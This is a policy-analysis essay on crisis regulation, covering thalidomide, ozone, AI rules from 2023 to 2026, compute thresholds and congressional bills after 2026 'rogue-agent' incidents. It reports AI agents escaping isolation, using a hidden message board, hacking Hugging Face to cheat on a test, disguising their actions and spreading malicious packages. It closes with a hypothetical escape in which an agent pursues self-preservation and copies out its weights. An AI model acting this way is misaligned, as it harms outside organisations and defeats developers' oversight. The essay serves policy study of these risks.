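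The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the response has reached the cause. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. That hole averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season, and one scientist estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

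### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

A crisis can also produce a useful law that has little to do with the crisis. Thalidomide was a German sedative that many women took for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide before its maker withdrew it in Germany in November 1961. Most Americans escaped harm because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the drug on inadequate safety evidence. But the company seeking approval had already given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for testing.

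Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, but his bill to limit drug patents had stalled. When newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress revived the bill without the patent limits and passed it unanimously that October. This resembles Romano's account of how ready-made proposals become law, except that Congress dropped the part Kefauver had cared about most.

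The new law is best known for requiring companies to prove a drug works before selling it. This requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. The law's tighter controls on drug trials fit the crisis better, since thalidomide had reached American patients through trials. Peltzman argued in 1973 that the proof requirement had sharply reduced the number of new drugs for little benefit, though new drugs were becoming rarer in other countries too. The FDA used the requirement to remove about 1,000 ineffective products. The law was probably worth having, but mostly for reasons unrelated to thalidomide.

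### Do crises usually produce hasty rules?

Thalidomide, Tylenol and ozone are only three cases. In *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) looked for broader patterns in ten case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. They found that responses "vary widely." Some were cosmetic changes that hid a lack of action. In others, governments created stronger incentives, required more openness, reorganized agencies or tightened standards. For instance, after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers, the American government broke up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and policed safety.

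So a hasty, badly aimed rule is one common result among several, and sometimes the problem is that nothing really changes. The book's ten cases from three industries are too few to show reliably how often each result occurs. Still, there are good reasons to expect haste in some fields. Like Romano, Giannetti (2026) notes that the wish to look decisive can lead officials to add poorly designed bank rules.

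Balleisen and colleagues suggest that governments create permanent expert agencies to investigate the causes of crises and recommend changes. The National Transportation Safety Board already does this for American air crashes. It can't write rules, so it has less reason to defend the existing ones. A permanent agency could also start work at once, whereas the 9/11 Commission did not exist until more than a year after the attacks.

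### What helped, and what may only seem to have helped

Five things appear to have helped the Tylenol response, the ozone response or both: a known mechanism, few producers, a workable substitute, measurable results and rules that were open to revision. But people study these cases because they succeeded, so the list could easily mislead. If nine in ten successes and nine in ten failures had a known mechanism, knowing the mechanism would not help predict success. Checking each condition against a failed response is a partial test, though critics chose most of the failures because they had gone wrong.

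Knowing the mechanism does not ensure that a response reaches the cause. When the Canadian government proposed banning the Flipper Zero, security researchers already understood how thieves were stealing cars, and the device could not carry out the usual attack. Molina and Rowland had published their chemistry four years before the spray-can ban. In both cases, the knowledge eventually let critics point to what the measure missed. At Gatwick, nobody could confirm that there was a drone, so a larger no-fly zone was little more than a guess.

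The number of producers seems to matter less than how easily new ones can start. A few chemical companies made most CFCs. Sex advertising was at least as concentrated, on Backpage and Craigslist, but most of the lost ads reappeared elsewhere. A website is much cheaper to start than a chemical plant. The Tylenol rule covered many drug companies, but the FDA already inspected them. Frontier AI also has few producers, but anyone can copy an open-weight model.

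A substitute has to be safer than what it replaces, as well as available. Travelers who drove to avoid baggage screening chose a more dangerous way to travel. When governments banned fentanyl variants as a class, some suppliers switched to nitazenes. Caplets are the best example of a good substitute, since they relieve a headache as well as capsules do and are much harder to poison unnoticed. HFCs were good enough to protect the ozone layer but created a climate problem that took another agreement to address.

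A response can work without measurable results, as the Tylenol seals probably did, although nobody can show how much they helped. But without measurements, a bad rule can survive for years. The evidence on Backpage's closure was too imprecise to settle whether trafficking fell, so both supporters and critics of the 2018 law could keep believing they were right. The ozone treaty had an unusual advantage because scientists could measure the banned gases directly in the air, wherever a factory was and whatever its government reported.

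Revision helped only when new evidence came with it. The PATRIOT Act's renewal deadlines achieved little while the bulk collection of phone records was still secret. The ozone treaty's members had a public scientific review to work from when they tightened the limits. The FDA could revise its packaging rule at any time, but it took 16 years and several more deaths before it required sealed capsules.

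Governments can create some of these conditions. The ozone treaty gave DuPont a market for substitutes, and public money paid for many of the instruments that detected the CFC-11 cheating. Making a technology expensive to copy is much harder once cheap copies exist, so acting early matters more for software than it did for refrigerants.

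## Did the AI rules of 2023 to 2025 target risks or headlines?

Of nine prominent AI measures from 2023 to 2025, three followed a specific harm, two followed the sudden popularity of a product, and four were meant to prevent disasters that had not happened. The rules that followed a harm mostly fit it fairly well. The preventive rules addressed larger dangers, but they relied on rough measures of those dangers and had more trouble surviving politically.

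| Measure | Trigger | Target | Stated risk | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's suspension of ChatGPT (March 2023) | Data leak | OpenAI's use of Italians' data | Unlawful data use, false information, no age checks | Ended April 2023 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | No single incident | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Threats to security and public safety | Revoked January 2025 |
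| US ruling on AI-voiced robocalls (February 2024) | Fake Biden calls in New Hampshire | Automated calls with AI voices | Fraud and deception of voters | In force |
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models (2024) | ChatGPT's popularity | Model developers, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | "Systemic risks" from the most advanced models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
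| California's SB 1047 (2024) | No single incident | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million | Mass casualties, attacks on infrastructure | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Government bans on DeepSeek (2025) | The app's popularity | One company's products | Data reaching the Chinese government | Most device bans had no end date |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | No single incident | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 50 or more deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | In force since January 2026 |
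| California's companion-chatbot law (October 2025) | Teenage suicides | Chatbots that can sustain a relationship | Self-harm | Stricter rules for children signed September 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | No single incident | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic harm | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

### Three rules that followed a harm

On March 20, 2023, ChatGPT leaked data about users' conversations and subscribers' payments, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority's grounds also included inaccurate personal information and the lack of any age check on a service meant for people over 13. Fixing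 those problems would not have prevented the leak, which came from a software bug, and other chatbots had similar problems. But the authority offered to lift the order if OpenAI met its conditions by April 30, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. The service returned on April 28 with clearer privacy notices and an age question.

The American robocall ruling was narrower. In January 2024, automated calls imitating President Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats to stay home from the primary. On February 8, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers generally need consent to use them. The press release's headline described such calls as illegal (FCC, 2024), but the ruling only applied existing restrictions to them, as JD Supra points out. The agency could act within weeks partly because it had opened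 an inquiry into AI robocalls the previous November, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The ruling fit the harm, but the FCC did not need it to punish Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls. It fined him $6 million under a separate law against falsifying caller ID.

California's chatbot law followed the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. It defines chatbots by capability, covering systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The first version protected minors only when the operator knew their age. In September 2026 Newsom signed Adam's Law, which replaced those provisions. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that operators must now determine users' ages or treat everyone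 as a child. They also need a plan for responding to talk of suicide, and a child's account must by default stop after one hour of continuous use or two hours in a day. The crisis plan addresses the danger directly. The time limits are a rough guess, since a child can have a harmful conversation in ten minutes, and the age rule burdens adults who would rather not prove their age.

### Banning DeepSeek by name

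In late January 2025 a free chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became the most downloaded app in Apple's American store. Within weeks Taiwan, Australia, several South Korean ministries and several American states had barred it from government devices.

Most officials gave the same reason, that sensitive data could reach the Chinese government. Taiwan's digital ministry warned that data could cross borders and leak. Australia's Home Affairs Department found an unacceptable security risk, and its minister, Tony Burke, said the decision was based on the risk, not the country involved. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas said he would not let the Chinese Communist Party infiltrate the state's infrastructure through data-harvesting apps. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, also mentioned censorship.

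The worry was reasonable because, under its own privacy policy, DeepSeek stored users' data in China, where the law requires companies to help the intelligence services. South Korea's privacy regulator stopped new downloads in February and later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their questions, abroad without their consent. The regulator let downloads resume in April after the company made changes.

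But a ban that named only DeepSeek left staff free to switch to other chatbots that stored their data in China and carried much the same risk, and many might have done so. The bans could also be too broad. DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, the model that made it famous, so an agency could run R1 on its own computers without sending anything to China. That would remove the concern that most officials named, though the model might still repeat official censorship or write insecure code.

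A rule for government devices could exclude any service that stores data where a foreign government can demand it, instead of naming DeepSeek. Naming DeepSeek was still defensible as an emergency measure, because staff knew exactly which app to delete and could easily do without one chatbot on an office phone. But the bans needed a deadline for officials to replace them with a general rule.

### What 10²⁵ operations can measure

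DeepSeek also revealed a weakness in the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The American order of 2023 used 10²⁶, as do SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. These numbers refer to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A common approximation for language models is:

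training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek V3, the model underlying R1, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the European threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched or beat the Llama model on most tasks, though training it took less than a tenth of the computing.

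*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) offers the best defense of these thresholds. Within a given method, more computing reliably produces a more capable model. Developers can estimate the amount before training begins, and the company that rents them the chips can check it. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to danger, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models regulators should look at, and use tests to decide what safeguards a model needs.

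Compute thresholds also do not affect hobbyists. By Heim and Koessler's figures, an A100, a data-center chip from 2020, can perform at most 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so it would need about 1,000 years to reach 10²⁵. The thresholds therefore apply to frontier scaling, even if they are a poor measure of its danger.

Compute thresholds become a worse measure of a model's abilities each year because developers keep finding more efficient methods. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year (a hypothetical rate), a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations in about two years. Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger one's answers, can also reduce the computing needed. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that regulators allow for up to a tenfold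 saving when developers reuse models in such ways.

Growing budgets also push ordinary models over the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 77 models exceeding 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, and 165 by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more unremarkable models while missing dangerous but efficient ones. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk."

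The other problem is that a model can improve its answers by using more computing at the time of use, either by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of computing per answer can usually make up for about 100 times less training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶. An answer that normally costs one cent would then cost $1 to $10. That would be too expensive for a company that answers millions of questions a day, but a criminal who needs a single working exploit could afford it. The thresholds are therefore weakest against harms that take only one success. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the American, European and British regimes and found that none attached any duty to computing at the time of use.

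Lawmakers have addressed some of these problems. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, and it can change the threshold. EU policymakers considered doing so after DeepSeek's success, according to Pinsent Masons. California's SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (later training in which the model learns from rewards) as well as for the original training run. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a state department must assess relevant developments every year. Heim and Koessler had advised against counting later training, partly because it was usually about 1% of the total. Developers have since spent much more on reinforcement learning, so California's broader count has held up better than the narrower one they recommended.

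The American executive order was never really tested before President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. When Pistillo and Villalobos checked at the end of 2024, no known model had crossed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although companies also had to report plans to train such a model.

### SB 1047 and harms that had not happened

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test their largest models for the ability to cause severe harm, take precautions, and be able to shut the models down. Annual outside audits would have begun in 2026. Eight of the state's members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical," according to Mission Local.

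In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill. First, it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Third, he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

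The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, answered that Newsom was criticizing it for doing both too little and too much. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he argued that companies' voluntary promises were unenforceable and that the veto left the companies with no binding federal or state limits. He also called it absurd to claim that the bill lacked an empirical basis, given the experts who had helped write it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill.

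Newsom's first objection was correct about compute thresholds, but it was a better argument for adding smaller models later than for regulating none. His second was weaker because it fits a hiring tool, which is dangerous only when someone uses it to hire, but not a model that can break into other computers, which may do so before anyone deploys it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. His demand for evidence is the hardest to judge fairly. There was little evidence of severe harm in 2024, but a rule meant to prevent the first disaster has to be passed before there is data on disasters.

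Wiener told Mission Local that he thought SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. He is probably right that the bill would have required it to be reported, because a model acting without a user's request counted as a safety incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of severe harm. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the break-in, because an auditor might have noticed weak containment or might have checked only the paperwork and missed it.

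### The narrower law that passed

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed the compute threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Unlike SB 1047, the law does not require outside audits. SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, leaves them voluntary.

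Late amendments weakened the bill. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they required developers to report some types of incidents only if they caused harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered by most of the law, and far less for the largest. Developers also no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they use internally, though they still had to give the state confidential summaries. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to industry lobbying.

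These limits mattered within a year. At a hearing in August 2026, Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's emergency services office, said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office added that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. It is sensible to exclude incidents like a stolen laptop, but the law's stated purpose is to warn of catastrophes, so it should cover incidents like agents escaping a test. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, but says California must ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

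New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Hochul signed it after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 has similar priorities, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. If these laws also define incidents mainly by the damage done, they could miss warning signs that cause little damage.

### Did it help to act before an incident?

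Romano's work on financial crises suggests that the worst rules would come right after an incident. These nine measures do not follow that pattern, although they are too few to prove much. The robocall ruling and the chatbot law both followed a harm, and both addressed how it had happened. The DeepSeek bans were the worst fit, because they followed a burst of publicity and officials named the product that was in the news.

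The rules written in advance were better targeted if most of the danger comes from frontier scaling. Their weakness was that lawmakers had to guess what a serious incident would look like. Lawmakers defined catastrophe in SB 53 as 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but the first major warning was a break-in that injured nobody.

Acting early also meant having less political support. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Trump revoked the executive order, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law only after they were narrowed. By contrast, California tightened its chatbot law within a year. The politics of the early rules changed after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53. On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered an expert group to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation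 Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

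## Were the responses to the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 aimed at the right target?

Most of the responses to the main rogue-agent incidents of 2026 targeted the right companies, the frontier developers that ran the agents. But the agents got loose during the developers' own training and tests, and the two leading bills in Congress handled such accidents poorly. Neither had passed by early December. None of the main proposals would ban hobbyist agents, but federal law still did not limit frontier scaling, so the prediction that governments would ban hobbyists and leave scaling alone was half wrong.

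### How OpenAI's agents got out

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It had meant to cut off many of the agents in these experiments from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got around both restrictions and used a server for installing software as a message board. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage on that server in early July did not know about the board. Their repairs accidentally erased it, and OpenAI went back to testing how well its models could hack. By July 8 the agents had built another board, and on July 11 they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

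The agents were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents believed the program would reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version did not check for cheating.

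Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Their review is a valuable outside check, but it depends on what the company agreed to show them.

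Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not notice it until July 19 and came forward on July 21.

In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* by LawAI, a legal research group. LawAI also describes a June breach of an Australian government health portal. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

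### Bills that were ready before the disclosure

Congress had several proposals ready when the news broke. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a printing date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI came forward, and its sponsors introduced it on July 23. The FRONTIER Act appeared the same day. It grew out of a broader draft that Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced on June 4 in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring dates the bill to June, apparently confusing it with the draft. Senator Warner had also proposed that the NSA test the most powerful models before their release, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). As Romano argues, ready-made proposals often become crisis laws, but these happened to concern the right companies.

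| Response | Who it covers | Main requirement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Keep the ability to shut systems down, obey emergency orders, report incidents | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for the largest | Publish risk information, report incidents, undergo audits | Not passed, under revision |
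| Stop Rogue AI Act | Organizations that use agents | Follow federal security standards, voluntary for most | Not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Everyone | Build no superintelligence, and pause advanced development until a regulator exists | Not passed |
| White House accord | Six technology companies | Use internal and external auditors | Signed in September, voluntary |
| EU AI Act's reporting duty | Developers of the most advanced models on the EU market | Report serious incidents | Binding, but of uncertain scope |

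The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after certain incidents. These include a loss of control, as well as unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or costs $100 million. But the definition covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and the Hugging Face attack began in a structured test. The government could argue that a test is no longer structured once agents enter somebody else's computers. A judge might disagree, and Congress could avoid the argument by ending the exception once a system reaches an outside computer.

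The bill improves on the June directive against Anthropic in another way. Its sponsors complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Their bill would create a dedicated power and let a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, get an answer within five days and go to court. The order would stay in force during reconsideration, which seems right for an emergency.

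The FRONTIER Act would set three tiers of requirements for AI developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its risks and notify the government of critical safety incidents. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. Those that have spent at least $10 billion and have revenue above $5 billion would have to let a licensed verifier examine their records at any time.

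Under the bill, the Commerce Department could also suspend work on a model, even one used only inside a company, but only if officials found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This power could apply to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, though the attack injured nobody. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, describes the gap as serious accidents in testing and training that do not threaten an imminent catastrophe. The bill's reporting rule partly fills this gap, since Trahan's office lists loss of control as reportable even if it causes no harm.

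### The other responses in Washington

The Stop Rogue AI Act responded directly to the Hugging Face breach, but it mostly concerns other organizations. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have a year to write standards for organizations that deploy agents, which would keep an inventory of their agents and records that nobody can alter. The records would address a real problem, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. But the standards would bind few organizations. Federal contractors bidding for new work would face pressure to meet them, while a laboratory testing its own models could ignore them.

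*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, goes much further. It would prohibit systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that can easily be modified to do so. The summary leaves unclear whether the standard is an average person or the best expert. If it is an average person, the ban might cover models that companies already sell. The accompanying pause on advanced development is the only measure in the table that would directly stop frontier scaling.

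Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September. The accord left room for future regulation but relied largely on voluntary steps, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify at the Senate hearing on September 30, Liu reported. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. The same day, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI's disclosure, so the Hugging Face attack cannot have prompted it.

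### What Europe required OpenAI to report

OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but not about RubyGems. Whether they discussed the Australian portal does not seem to be publicly known. LawAI thinks unclear law may partly explain the incomplete reporting. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a hack that causes no physical damage may not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but they do not bind courts.

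It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to models that are not on the EU market, and OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, also took part, and LawAI argues that its involvement brought the whole incident under the Act. An identical attack by unreleased models alone might have gone unreported. The duty to report falls on the right companies, but it may depend on whether a model has been released, which has little to do with the danger.

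California's law did not require a report either. LawAI has proposed amending it so that developers would have to report an autonomous cyberattack, or a model's evasion of its developer's controls, whether or not it did any harm. This is better than asking a company to judge whether its own model has become more dangerous, because staff can observe these events. The evasion category may be too broad, though. OpenAI says that even today's models cheat on tasks, usually through simple shortcuts, and officials could receive so many trivial reports that they overlook a serious one.

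LawAI would also apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's models. Under the current law, an incident counts only if it involves a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI's research model exceeded that threshold. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold and could have the same problem.

### Did weak actors come first?

The seven main federal proposals included Warner's testing plan, his AI AGENT Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act. As written, four of the seven were aimed at the most advanced models. The other three would put some burden on smaller organizations or individuals, mainly through security standards, registration and liability, but none would ban hobbyist agents. The Kill Switch Act exempts anyone who operates or supplies a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan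 FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, a sponsor promised to regulate only a "handful of companies."

None of these seven proposals had become binding law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had no consensus on a federal framework, and the Associated Press reported much the same in December. The only federal order that had stopped the use of a frontier model was the June directive against Anthropic, which Commerce withdrew after 18 days. OpenAI delayed some of its frontier training after the attack, but no law required it to.

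The choice of target probably had a lot to do with who was responsible. OpenAI, a large American company that Congress could question and regulate, identified itself within days, so nobody could plausibly blame a hobbyist. But bills already in draft had the same target, and one episode isn't enough to tell which reason mattered more. The company's nationality may also have affected the type of rule. When officials worried about DeepSeek, a large and identifiable Chinese company, they banned its products by name, whereas none of these bills would ban OpenAI's.

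### Too weak or too broad?

Many critics said the measures were too weak. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the accord, which the White House called "morally binding," because a company could decide it was no longer bound. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, supported the Kill Switch Act but said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) pointed out that a shutdown would depend on profit-driven companies cooperating, and that a future model might get around the switch.

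The bill partly addresses the worry about cooperation by setting penalties of up to $20 million for each day that a company defies an order. The second worry is harder to address, because a shutdown control might not work if it runs on a system that agents have taken over. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters.

Several groups complained that the responses were too broad. In June more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly divided between the parties, asked Congress to remove the part of the earlier draft that would override state AI laws, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They had good reason to worry, because the FRONTIER Act would still stop states from adding their own duties on audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks. A weak federal definition of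 an incident could therefore prevent California from adopting a better one. The bill's defenders reply that one national standard spares developers from following fifty different ones.

Other objections applied to any slowdown. Senator Joni Ernst told the September hearing that China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. But even if China controlled its agents, it could still train more powerful models, so his argument only partly addresses Ernst's objection. Her objection is also much stronger against the Sanders–Casar pause than against incident reports, which need not slow research.

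### Congress in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member voted. Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, so a strict law would need either his agreement or enough Republican votes to override him. Bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

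Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a report that her new version would override only weaker state laws, require companies to report more incidents, and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Those audits would aim the bill more directly at frontier scaling. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not agreed to the changes. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to go further, with a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist.

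House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to quickly identify the causes of AI failures and advise Congress. This could make a hasty, badly aimed law less likely. But the caucus will rely on its members' contacts in industry and government, and companies are unlikely to volunteer information they want to hide.

### If the agents had had no known owner

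When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not know whether the attacker had jailbroken a commercial model or used an open-weight one. It had reported the attack to the police, and five days passed before OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If OpenAI had never linked the attack to its models, the new bills would have been of little use, because Homeland Security can't order an unknown company to shut down a model, and victims can't use liability rules without knowing whom to sue.

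Open-weight models would have posed a different problem. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that operate a system and offer it to others as a service. Homeland Security would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the bill's definitions each year, but no definition would let a developer recall a copy someone has already downloaded.

Lawmakers would then have looked for someone they could act against, such as sites that host open models, Chinese developers or hobbyists. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new Congress to examine the hosting of Chinese open-weight models in any case. It adds that a high-profile cyberattack using AI could give lawmakers room for more sweeping legislation. Some duties on hosts might be sensible, such as recording who uploads each model. But a ban on hosting open models would have hurt the victim, Hugging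 Face, which distributes them.

The conditions that favored a focus on large developers in July 2026 may not last. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, Rep. Ted Lieu argued for quick action, saying that advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies. Once an open-weight model does the same, such hacking will no longer be a reason to concentrate on the large developers.

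## Which measures after a rogue AI outbreak would treat the symptom, and which the cause?

If an outbreak started in a laboratory, rules on training, containment and the protection of model weights would come closest to treating the cause. Takedowns, software patches and a ban on hobbyist agents would mostly treat symptoms. If it started with weights that a developer had published, laboratory containment would do little, and the decision to publish would matter most. Officials would probably have to act before they knew how the outbreak had started.

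### Five steps to an outbreak

An outbreak needs roughly five things to happen:

1. A developer trains a capable model with unsafe tendencies.
2. The model escapes, someone steals it, or the developer publishes it.
3. Its agents find computing power and money.
4. They find poorly defended systems to break into.
5. Nobody detects them in time, or nobody can stop them.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect escaped AI systems, describes a hypothetical case that includes most of these steps. After a routine change to its reward function, an agent inside a laboratory starts trying to preserve itself. Over several weeks, it gets extra computing power through requests that look legitimate and uses stolen credentials to copy its weights to outside servers. It then pays for more servers with money earned by reporting software bugs.

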